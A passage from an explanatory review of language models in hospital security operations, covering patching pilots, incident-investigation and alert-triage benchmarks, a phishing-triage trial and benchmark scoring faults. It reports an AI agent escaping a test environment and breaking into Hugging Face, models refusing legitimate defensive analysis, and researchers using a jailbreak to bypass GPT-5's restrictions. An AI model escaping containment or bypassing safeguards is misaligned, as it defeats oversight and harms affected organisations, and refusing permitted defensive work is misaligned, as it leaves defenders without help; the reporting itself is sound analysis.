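| Average time | 13.8 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| Working and secure patches | 8 | 7 |
| Fake fixes | 0 | 2 |
| Ran out of time | 7 | 5 |

The researchers had expected the chatbot to save time but lead to more fake fixes. The pilot can't confirm or refute this, because if two fake fixes fell at random among the 32 attempts, both would land in the same condition almost half the time. The time saving is also doubtful, since more attempts hit the time limit with the chatbot than without it.

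The chatbot was GPT-4o mini, an old and inexpensive model, and the students knew little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved. They said they relied on the chatbot's answers and did little to check them. In the main experiment, 60 freelance developers will have a choice of three models and 30 minutes per program.

Professional developers were less impressed in an earlier study by Steenhoek and colleagues, which Biolo and colleagues summarize. Seventeen developers tried a tool based partly on GPT-4 on their own companies' code and found only 25% of its fixes useful without significant problems. Many fixes contained placeholder code that the developers would have had to complete themselves.

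## Sorting alerts and investigating incidents

After installing a fix, the hospital's staff still have to go back through the alerts and logs to find out whether someone used the flaw before they closed it. Suppose one of Wednesday's alerts is for an error that the web server returned to a visitor. The visitor may have followed a broken link, or may be trying thousands of addresses in search of a hidden page. The alert looks the same in both cases, so the staff have to search the logs for other requests from the same computer.

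A model given an exam question or a threat report has everything it is supposed to read, but an agent investigating an alert has to decide which logs to search, over what period, and when to stop. It can reason correctly from what it found and still be wrong because it searched the wrong hour. A missed attack is also far more harmful than a false alarm, partly because nobody is likely to look again at an alert that the agent has closed.

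### Twenty-five incidents and 229 questions

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, took 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. Each incident comes with files, such as recorded network traffic or a copy of a computer's memory, and several questions, 229 in all. Some of the original questions gave away part of the answer. Asking which address carried out a port scan, for example, tells the model that a port scan took place, so the researchers asked whether there was any evidence of one. They connected 11 models to the same simple agent, which could run forensic tools, read the output and choose the next command. These are some of the results:

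| Model | Correct answers, average per incident | Incidents fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81.7% | 8 of 25 |
| GPT-5 | 80.7% | 5 of 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.0% | 4 of 25 |
| GPT-4o | 57.9% | 3 of 25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.5% | 1 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 0 of 25 |

Jajodia and colleagues describe continuous progress over 18 months. On network traffic of medium difficulty, GPT-4o answered 43% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 86%. On questions about how attackers hid their activity, the share answered rose from 51% to 74%. In the hardest memory incident, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered eight of 15 questions and its successor only five.

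Even the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, fully solved only eight of the 25 incidents. An incident has about nine questions, and a model with an independent 82% chance of answering each one correctly would fully solve about four of the 25. Claude solved more because its errors tended to cluster. The strongest models most often failed because one answer depended on another. For example, a model that fails to extract a malicious PDF from the network traffic can't answer the later questions about what the PDF did.

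Weaker models often failed in ways that an analyst would notice. Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 63% of the questions, often after repeating the same command, and GPT-4o gave up on 26%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave up on fewer than 2%. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-4o, but wrong answers made up 63% of its failures, compared with 42% of GPT-4o's. The hospital would therefore see fewer failures from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but a larger share of them would look like finished work.

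### Incidents the models may have seen before

Solutions to the 25 incidents are available online, so Jajodia and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on seven network incidents published after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60% of the 68 questions and GPT-4o answered 37%, compared with averages of 69% and 51% on the network incidents in the main test.

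The researchers conclude that contamination had little influence, because Claude still beat GPT-4o. But having seen the older answers could have raised both models' scores without changing their ranking. The drop in scores doesn't prove contamination either, since the new incidents may have been harder and, with 68 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points.

GPT-5 correctly answered 17 of 20 questions about four incidents published after its training data ended. GPT-4o correctly answered 15 of the same 20, about twice its rate on the other new incidents, so these four were probably easy. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was too recent for a similar check.

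Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, checked for contamination more directly, by taking away the model's tools. They used 31 questions from a public competition run by Splunk, a company that sells log-search software. The questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection. A model with no access to the logs should do badly, because it can't look up what happened. The scores, in percent of the available points, were:

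| Model | No tools, question only | No tools, but with earlier answers | With log search and other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.0 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5 | 77.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 14.6 | 19.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.9 | 62.1 | 81.0 |

The middle column is there because, for 23 of the 31 questions, the full test also supplied the answers to earlier, related questions. This made the test easier than a real investigation, in which an early mistake carries over. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, but it could get three quarters of the points without looking at any logs. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly lower with tools and very little without them, so its score is much better evidence that it can investigate.

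More searching didn't reliably produce better answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash made 4,450 tool calls and earned 73.0% of the points, while Claude Opus 4.8 needed only 603 calls. Doubling DeepSeek's spending limit raised its score by less than a point. Bianco (2026), in *Choose your fighter*, tested 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on 80,054 simulated log records and also found that more reasoning effort often cost more without improving the result, and sometimes made it worse. His models had to judge whether the logs were real or synthetic, and the right answer was always "synthetic", so a model biased towards that answer would have done well.

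### Alerts with the evidence attached

Jajodia and colleagues also tested four of their models on 135 alerts, 55 of them real attacks and 80 false alarms. Each alert came with a short recording of network traffic, and the model had to decide whether it was a real attack.

| Model | Attacks recognised (of 55) | False alarms recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
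| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 46 |

GPT-5 made only three mistakes, all of them missed attacks. Claude made more mistakes but missed only one attack, so a hospital that worries most about missed attacks might prefer it. GPT-5 raised no false alarms, but with only 80 examples, its true false-positive rate could still be about 4%, which would produce some 400 false alarms among 10,000 mostly harmless alerts.

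Judging how far an attack has got seems harder than recognising one. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 216 extracts from attacks, each combining records from the computer, the application and the network. The models had to classify each extract as showing preparation, execution, a result or insufficient evidence. The best model was right 44.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and some correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The hospital needs this judgement to decide whether to block one address or disconnect a server that an intruder already controls.

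### Alerts with only a search tool

In both of these tests, the researchers had already selected the evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had the model find it. They loaded four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, into a SIEM, the software a SOC uses to store and search its logs. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, contains 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of them from the attack. The agent receives one alert, searches for more evidence, and then escalates or dismisses the alert.

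The researchers used a single model, GPT-4.1, and organised its work in five common ways:

- Direct prompting: the model makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct: it makes up to five searches, choosing each one after reading the previous result.
- Self-consistency: it carries out three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- Self-Refine: it reviews its own decision and may change it.
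- Chain-of-verification: it writes questions to check its decision, answers them, and then decides again.

Direct prompting, the simplest method, did best, with an F1 of 0.744. It still dismissed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. Chain-of-verification did worst, dismissing 70.2% while processing more than six times as much text.

Having the model review its own decision introduced more errors than it fixed. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and chain-of-verification corrected 25 but made 132 wrong. Asking "are you sure?" had a similar effect on the medical exam answers described earlier. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the ones it had.

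The researchers also found that agents often dismissed an attack after an empty search. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, or that the agent searched the wrong computer or too short a period, and none of the five methods made the agent check which was true.

However, empty searches can't explain most of the missed attacks. Across the five methods, the agents wrongly dismissed attack alerts 602 times, and in 391 of those cases they had found at least some records. Better searches might not have prevented all of the other 211 errors, because useful records may be harder to find for the most difficult alerts. But at least one method caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, which suggests that the necessary evidence was usually available.

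The false-negative rate of 40.4% is also a share of alerts, and one attack can set off many, so it doesn't mean that four attacks in ten went unnoticed. Of the 225 attack alerts, 126 came from a search for hidden pages on a web server and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Direct prompting escalated 86 of the first and 47 of the second. An analyst who received even a few of them would have learned that someone was probing the server.

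### A procedure with four roles

Tsegai and colleagues then designed their own procedure, AIDA, for the same model and search tools. It divides the work among four roles. Three are separate uses of the language model, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software.

1. The Strategist decides what evidence it needs and requests up to five searches.
2. The Executor checks each request, runs it and adds the result to a permanent record. It records an empty result differently from a search that failed.
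3. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the records that support it.
4. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for contradictions and for missing evidence that could change the verdict.
5. The Judge weighs both sides and either decides or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds.

The Judge may escalate an alert only if there is concrete evidence of an attack. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case, so finding nothing isn't enough by itself.

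In one case, a user had logged in to an email account seven times in three minutes. The Strategist classified this as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary's counterargument was that all seven logins had succeeded, that they came from one address inside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%, and raised about 12 false alarms, giving it an F1 of 0.958. It cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with $0.016 for the cheapest of the five methods. A SOC with 10,000 alerts a day would pay about $1,090 daily instead of $160.

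### Where the improvement came from

The debate between the roles, AIDA's most distinctive feature, didn't reduce the number of missed attacks. The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. The whole drop in missed attacks, from 40.4% to 3.1%, must therefore have come from the investigation stage.

A smaller experiment on 300 alerts supports this. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full procedure, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The full procedure raised one false alarm instead of about five, which lifted F1 from 0.917 to 0.952, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

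Only ten of the Strategist's 225 attack investigations included a search that returned nothing, compared with between 97 and 208 for each of the five earlier methods. The experiments don't show why, because the Executor's checks, the way it records results and the instructions to the model all changed at once. The researchers had also tuned those instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days, but apparently hadn't done the same for the earlier methods.

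Tsegai and colleagues designed both AIDA and the benchmark. The benchmark has an unusual weakness, because two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. The test therefore left out the hospital's actual problem with such alerts, which is that broken links and attackers both cause errors. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have an F1 of 0.99, better than AIDA's, without any investigation. The comparison isn't fair to AIDA, because writing that program would require knowing the answers.

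The most dangerous events were rare in the test. Only two alerts came from the attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them. It also missed all three alerts from a scan for running services.

On a second recorded attack, AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts among 337 alerts in total, with two false alarms. This is good evidence that it works outside the four days on which the researchers tuned it. They report no results for the five standard methods on that attack, so the size of AIDA's advantage over them was measured only on the first recording.

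### 167 analysts and a phishing agent

All these tests leave out the analyst who receives the agent's verdict, but *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) included human participants. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that sorts the suspicious emails employees report.

The analysis covers 167 professional analysts from outside the company, whom Bono had randomly assigned to three groups. The 52 analysts in the control group worked without the agent. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it flagged as malicious were at the front of their queue. The 59 in the "blind" group had their emails sorted the same way but didn't know an agent was involved. Everyone classified 25 emails, five of them malicious, and earned more for working quickly and accurately.

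The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails from which Bono drew the queues. So, to find out how analysts react to mistakes, he included in each queue one malicious email falsely labelled "not malicious" and one harmless email falsely labelled "malicious", each with a plausible explanation. He told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

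Bono reports that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but no group worked that fast. The figure is calculated for a different way of working, in which analysts never open the emails that the agent labels harmless. It also assumes that the agent is always right and that about 12% of emails are malicious. The gain falls to 3.1 times if 80% of the emails the agent flags are malicious, it flags 80% of all the malicious emails, and 20% of the queue is malicious.

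Bono attributes 83% of this gain to analysts having fewer emails to open and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. If 12% of emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent opens between eight and nine emails for every malicious one, while an analyst who sees only the emails that a perfect agent flags opens one.

When analysts went through the whole queue, the agent saved little or no time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they match its other timings only if they are minutes for all 25 emails. The aware group spent longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each instead of 1.9.

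Accuracy improved mainly because analysts raised fewer false alarms. The control group had a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 0.79. With the imperfect agent and the shorter queue, precision would be 0.88 and recall 0.70. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the drop in recall at four points and concludes that protection does not suffer. But his p-value of 0.497 implies a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 8.

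### When the agent wrongly called an email harmless

Analysts in the aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that came with a false "not malicious" verdict. The control group, which saw similar emails without a verdict, missed 17%. A false "malicious" verdict had much less effect. The aware group wrongly flagged 54% of the harmless emails that came with one, and the control group wrongly flagged 48% of similar emails.

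Antipov (2026) claims in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian article on AI in SOCs, that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as those working without it. The claim probably comes from Bono's trial, where the ratio was 2.7. That ratio applies only to cases in which the agent was wrong. Each analyst saw just one such case, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and nine of 52.

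The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. The aware group always saw the misleading email after the first five, among 19 harmless ones, where an analyst might expect nothing dangerous. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts. Its miss rate would show how much the order mattered, but Bono doesn't report it.

He takes the result as a reason to let the agent close the emails it considers harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it anyway. But even the misled analysts caught 54% of the agent's misses, and if nobody opens those emails, nobody will catch any. For an agent that finds 80% of malicious emails, and analysts who confirm 88% of the ones it flags correctly, the choice looks like this:

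Flagged emails only: 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 70% of malicious emails caught

Whole queue: 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.54 ≈ 81% caught

Reviewing the whole queue took about 50 minutes, and reviewing only the five flagged emails would take about 14. Whether the extra 11 points are worth the added time depends on what else the analysts would do with that time and how often the agent misses a malicious email. An agent that missed only one in a hundred would leave the analysts very little to find. The hospital could also check a random sample of the closed emails, which would at least give an estimate of how often the agent is wrong.

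### What SOC staff delegate

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The interviewees included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. All had already used language models, so they may view the technology more favourably than their colleagues do.

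They mostly used the models for work with text. Several SOCs used them to draft incident reports, which analysts find tedious to write, or to train new staff. Others used them to write search queries or small programs and to explain logs from unfamiliar devices. Almost everyone found the models helpful for summarising threat reports. The extraction tests described earlier give some reason for caution, because a summary can attach a background detail to the wrong attack, and a reader who skips the original won't notice.

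Most wanted people to keep making the decisions about detecting and analysing attacks. "You cannot roll the dice when generating alarms," one said. A common complaint was that general-purpose models lack information about what is normal in a particular organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious without the backup schedule. The hospital runs backups too, and even a better model wouldn't recognise them unless someone gave it the schedule.

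The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said that it already used a model to automate part of its response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within a short time. Others thought automatic action was too risky, but one analyst argued that reacting late was worse than locking an account by mistake, since an administrator could unlock it the next day.

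The interviewees rated over-reliance as the greatest of the five risks they discussed, above hallucination. A manager said it develops when people check the model's work, find it correct, skip the next check because that is easier, and then skip another. Interviewees also named time pressure and fatigue as causes, and a few admitted that they didn't always verify answers. Some pointed out that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although many see junior staff as the people the models help most.

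These are opinions, and the study didn't measure how often anyone skipped a check. But they fit the phishing trial, where analysts trusted "not malicious" verdicts too much even though they knew some were wrong. Many interviewees would rather have a model that raises too many alarms. Such a model would miss fewer attacks, but in a SOC where most alerts are already false, it would also add to the workload that leads people to skip checks.

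### When a model refuses to help

If a chatbot refuses to explain a strange script on a hospital's server, the staff can't over-rely on its answer, but they lose time while an intruder may still be in the network.

Defenders ran into such refusals after an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент. Фильтры безопасности начали мешать разбирать реальные атаки* (Antipov, 2026), Hugging Face's staff tried to use AI to reconstruct what the agent had done. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack almost like carrying one out. The staff then completed the reconstruction with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, which they ran on their own computers.

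Antipov was summarising *The safety penalty*, an August 2026 article by Talos, Cisco's security research group. The "penalty" is the work that defenders lose when safeguards block them. Talos argues that safeguards get stricter as models become better at security tasks, so the penalty may grow. An attacker can avoid it by choosing a model with weaker restrictions, while a SOC that depends on one cloud provider has to accept that provider's rules.

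Benchmarks can hide this problem. GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors in the 25-incident test, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions, so that it could finish every incident. It scored 80.7% with some of its safeguards bypassed. A hospital employee who asked the same questions without the jailbreak might have received fewer answers.

How often models refuse depends heavily on the task. In Kassianik and colleagues' log investigations, Claude Fable 5 refused at some point in five of 93 attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 in two and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. On a set of hacking challenges, Fable refused all 117 attempts and Sol refused 106. A model that rarely refuses to help with routine alerts may still refuse in a serious incident, because searching logs is clearly defensive, while taking apart an intruder's tools looks much more like the hacking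 challenges.

Refusals also protect people, since an attacker can claim to be a defender. As a compromise, the provider can check who is asking. After Kassianik and colleagues' account passed an OpenAI verification step, Sol's success rate on the hacking challenges rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although the researchers caution that other things may have changed between the two runs.

Talos recommends that organisations record how often their models refuse legitimate requests. According to Antipov, its other suggestions include keeping a model under the organisation's own control and automatically sending that model the requests the cloud model rejects.

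A small model can serve as a fallback. In Tsegai and colleagues' 300-alert experiment, Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a single powerful computer, matched GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.952 when both used AIDA. But Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size, scored 0.098. The hospital would therefore need to test its fallback model on its own alerts before an incident forces it to rely on that model.

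## How the test setup changes the score

To shortlist fallback models, the hospital's staff would probably look up scores on published benchmarks. Those scores depend partly on how the researchers ran the test, just as results in the patching experiments depended partly on the build instructions. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by running ten models on eight security benchmarks, with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions in total. They found 15 recurring faults, and fixing one sometimes changed a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

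The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose models that anyone can download, and four that developers had trained further on security material.

### Five steps from question to score

The audit treats a benchmark score as the result of five steps, each of which works on the output of the one before:

Score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

The steps in the formula run from the inside out. D is the dataset, P is the prompt, and I is inference, the step in which the model m writes a reply. E extracts and marks the answer, and A is aggregation, which combines the marks into one figure. Two researchers who test the same model on the same questions can still get different scores if their P, I, E or A differ.

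Berriche and colleagues found faults at every step:

- Dataset: some gold labels are wrong. One question in RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, concerns the length of a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content. The label is 60 bytes, but the sum is 52.
- Prompt: CyberMetric's prompt told models to reply in the form "ANSWER: X", where X stood for a letter. Gemma-4 copied the X itself in 404 of 500 replies and scored 4.0%. With a clearer prompt and other repairs, it scored 95.2%.
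- Inference: RedSage-Bench's software stopped every reply at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it answered.
- Extraction: in one CTI-Bench task, Gemma-4 gave a readable answer to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the software left unreadable replies out of the count, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.
- Aggregation: another benchmark, SecEval, counts unreadable replies as wrong, and Gemma-4 scored 9.5% on it. A table with both percentages would suggest that Gemma-4 was 90.5 points better at the CTI-Bench task. Under the same rules it scored 70.9% on that task and 78.3% on SecEval.

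### Qwen3.6 and the first line break

The packet question can show how the inference fault produced a score of zero.

1. The dataset supplies the question, four options and the label.
2. The prompt asks for the letter of the right option.
3. Qwen3.6 starts by writing out its reasoning, and a line break comes near the beginning. The software ends the reply there.
4. The extraction program receives an empty text, finds no letter and marks the question wrong.
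5. The same thing happens on the other questions, so the average is 0.0%.

The rule is sensible for a model that gives a letter and then rambles. It fails for a model that reasons first.

Berriche and colleagues let Qwen3.6 write to the end, allowed longer replies, and removed the reasoning before looking for the letter. Its scores on the benchmark's five parts then ranged from 81.4% to 90.1%:

Average = (88.8 + 83.7 + 85.4 + 81.4 + 90.1) / 5 = 85.9

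This average also depends on how the parts are weighted. The last part has 10,000 questions and the others have 5,000 each, so weighting every question equally would give 86.6.

The gain of 85.9 points comes from three changes made together. The original software also limited replies to 100 tokens, which would probably have cut off much of the reasoning even without the rule about line breaks. On the packet question, a model that finishes its reasoning and answers 52 bytes is still marked wrong because the labelled answer is incorrect.

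Qwen3.6 has at least four possible scores on this benchmark:

| How the answer is obtained and marked | Qwen3.6's score |
|---|---|
| Written reply, stopped at the first line break | 0.0% |
| No written reply; the software picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability | 59.2% |
| Full written reply, marked by a script | 85.9% |
| Full written reply, marked by another language model | 87.3% |

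A careful researcher would notice the 0.0% score, since even blind guessing would score higher, but a plausible wrong score is harder to catch. GPT-OSS-20B scored 25.5% on RedSage-Bench with a marking script and 84.7% with the researchers' repairs. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model knew nothing about security.

Marking rules can change a score by a similar amount even when the replies stay the same. Primus-Merged, one of the security models, scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when its whole reply had to match the right answer and 80.0% when the reply only had to begin with it. The scores differed because the model usually gave the answer letter first and then kept writing.

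### Wrong labels among the suspect questions

To find wrong labels, Berriche and colleagues looked for questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the label. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer had chosen the same supposedly wrong one. This produced 1,140 suspect questions. GPT-5.4, with its search restricted to authoritative sources such as vulnerability databases and technical standards, then checked 998 of them:

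| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| Label right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Label and the models' answer both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed 50 of these results and confirmed 46.

The 23.8% error rate applies only to the questions the researchers had picked out as suspicious, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The 238 wrong labels make up about 0.5% of all the questions in the audit. The true rate may be higher, since the method misses any wrong label that most models share, perhaps because they learned it from the same web page. It also misses questions on which the models' answers are scattered.

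Some of the "wrong" labels reflect disagreements between official sources. For CVE-2021-42141, CTI-Bench uses the National Vulnerability Database's rating of 9.8. CISA rated the same flaw 7.5, because the description mentions only that an attacker could make a device unavailable. GPT-5.4's answer matched CISA's. NIST and the organisations that submit vulnerabilities often disagree in the same way.

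Errors at this rate can't produce swings of 80 points, but they could decide which of two closely matched models comes first.

### What CTI-Bench and AthenaBench test

Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), in *CTIBench*, assembled five tasks from the work of threat analysts. Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *AthenaBench*, followed with more recent material and a sixth task. The number of questions in each task is:

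| Task | CTI-Bench | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Answer multiple-choice questions about threats and defences | 2,500 | 3,000 |
| Match a CVE description with its type of weakness | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Give the CVSS severity rating for a CVE description | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Identify MITRE ATT&CK techniques in a description | 60 | 500 |
| Name the attacker behind a campaign | 50 | 100 |
| Choose countermeasures for an attack | – | 500 |

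Both benchmarks ask for severity ratings, but they report the results differently. CTI-Bench gives the mean absolute deviation (MAD), which is the average distance between the model's CVSS score and the official one. AthenaBench converts it to a percentage:

Severity accuracy = 1 − MAD / 7.7

The 7.7 is the difference between the lowest and highest official scores in the dataset, 2.3 and 10. GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means that its scores were off by an average of 1.1 points, not that it rated 85.4% of the flaws correctly. An error of that size is enough to move Monday's flaw from 9.8 to 8.7 and out of the critical range. A program that gave every flaw a score near the middle of the range would get at least about 50%.

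CTI-Bench tests whether models can identify attackers from real threat reports with the names removed. One score counts only correct answers, and another also credits plausible ones. GPT-4 scored 52% on the first and 86% on the second. When the correct answer was MuddyWater, GPT-4 got credit for a plausible answer by naming APT35, a different group that also operates from Iran. Whether such an answer deserves credit depends on its use. It could help a hospital judge which countries' hackers are interested in it, but it could also lead staff to search their logs for the wrong malware.

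AthenaBench gives no credit for naming a related group. Its descriptions list facts that GPT-5 extracted from threat reports, without the attacker's name. GPT-5 scored highest, at 39%, and reached 63% when it could search the web. Alam and colleagues note that GPT-5 may have had a modest advantage because it helped write the test.

### Similar tasks, different rankings

If two tasks measure the same skill, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Berriche and colleagues checked this with Kendall's tau-b, which compares models two at a time. Ten models form 45 pairs. C is the number of pairs that both tasks put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders:

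τ-b = (C − D) / √[(45 − T₁) × (45 − T₂)]

T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no overall agreement.

The models' rankings agreed only weakly between the two severity tasks (Kendall's tau-b of 0.29) and between the two attacker tasks (0.24). Without ties, a tau-b of 0.29 would mean that 29 of the 45 possible pairs of models were in the same order on both tasks and 16 were in opposite orders. For 0.24, the counts would be 28 and 17. Two random rankings of ten models would reach 0.29 or more about 15% of the time.

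The audit attributes the disagreement largely to incompatible scoring rules, including partial credit. Llama-3.3 named the right attacker in 22 of CTI-Bench's 50 reports and a related group in another 13, so it scored 44%, or 70% if related groups count. It scored 0% on AthenaBench.

Partial credit explains part of that gap, but 44 points would remain without it. It doesn't seem to be the main reason the rankings differ, either. For nine of the ten models, the scores in the paper give a tau-b correlation of 0.28 with partial credit and 0.20 without it. When the researchers ran both tasks with one common setup, the correlation rose to 0.57. That setup also fixed faults in how the original software prompted models and read their replies, and Llama-3.3's score on AthenaBench rose from 0% to 18%. Answers that the original software failed to read may therefore have affected the rankings more than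 partial credit did, although nine models are too few to be sure.

For severity, the cause may be where the software looks for the rating. CTI-Bench's software takes the last CVSS rating anywhere in the reply, while AthenaBench's reads only the final line. On identical replies, the two rules gave different results in 30.4% of cases where at least one found a rating. The conversion to a percentage can't be the cause, because a smaller average error always gives a higher percentage. The published tau-b of 0.29 may also understate the agreement, since the original severity scores in the paper's appendix give about 0.58.

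### A few broken runs or a general problem

Many of the largest score changes each affected only one model, whose replies the software was discarding. The line-break rule affected only Qwen3.6. SecEval's software limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The software saved the error messages as replies, found an occasional A, B, C or D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

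Failures like these show that nobody should trust a score without looking at some of the replies. They are weak evidence of how much the setup changes a properly working model's score, and several of the median effects are much smaller. The median was 1.3 points for different ways of extracting answers, 2.8 for using written replies instead of option probabilities, and 7 for changes in prompting style. But the median gap between the attacker scores on CTI-Bench and AthenaBench was 33.5 points.

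Rankings moved more. Under the common setup, which used the same rules for prompts, reply length and marking wherever the tasks allowed, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. Some of these moves were side effects of repairs to other models, as on CyberMetric:

| Model | Original score | Original rank | Score under common setup | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
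| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.8% | 1 | 96.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 2 | 96.0% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6 | 92.2% | 3 | 95.6% | 3 |
| Gemma-4 | 4.0% | 9 | 95.2% | 4 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 89.8% | 5 | 90.2% | 8 |

RedSage-Qwen3 fell three places although its score went up slightly, because models with broken runs recovered and overtook it.

In another respect, nine out of ten is too low. The audit lists no change in rank for GPT-5.4 on SecEval, which makes sense only if the comparison started from its repaired score of 81.4%. If it had started from the original 0.3%, GPT-5.4 would have risen from last place to first, and all ten models would have moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark.

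Berriche and colleagues also tested whether the choice of questions could explain the new rankings. They drew 5,000 random samples of the questions, and every move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. However, they treated the original ranking as fixed and didn't repeat the models' runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The consequences for the hospital depend on which models it is considering. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both kept their ranks on five of the eight benchmarks, usually at the top. But all four security models fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS, the widely copied set of 100 computer-security questions. Primus-Nemotron dropped from first place with 87% to eighth with 76%. Each score is uncertain by about 7.5 points because the test has only 100 questions, but first place on it would still be a poor reason to choose a specialised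 model.

### The judge in the common setup

One choice in the common setup was to use an LLM, GPT-5.4, as the judge. It read every reply, stated what the answer was and marked it. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models tested, so it marked its own replies.

This seems to have made little difference. Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the replies of the other nine models, and the two judges agreed on 99.6% of 437,508 decisions. GPT-5.4 gave itself a score only 0.22 points higher than Claude did. People who checked a random sample of 80 decisions found no mistakes. In a sample of 120 difficult cases, the judge was right in 113, or 94%.

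These checks mostly cover easy decisions, because about 85% of the marking was for multiple-choice questions. For those, the judge usually only has to find a letter and compare it with the label. The second judge did not mark CTI-Bench's attacker task, which requires knowing whether two names refer to the same group.

Other evidence supports using LLM judges to match answers. Hakim and Song tested several matching methods against human reviewers' decisions on statements extracted from threat reports. No mechanical rule agreed with the reviewers more than 70% of the time, while an LLM judge agreed far more often. Judging a whole document is harder because it has no single right answer. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, warn that a general-purpose model may not share security staff's view of what makes a good incident report. They interviewed 15 practitioners and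 turned the practitioners' criteria into a checklist for the judge.

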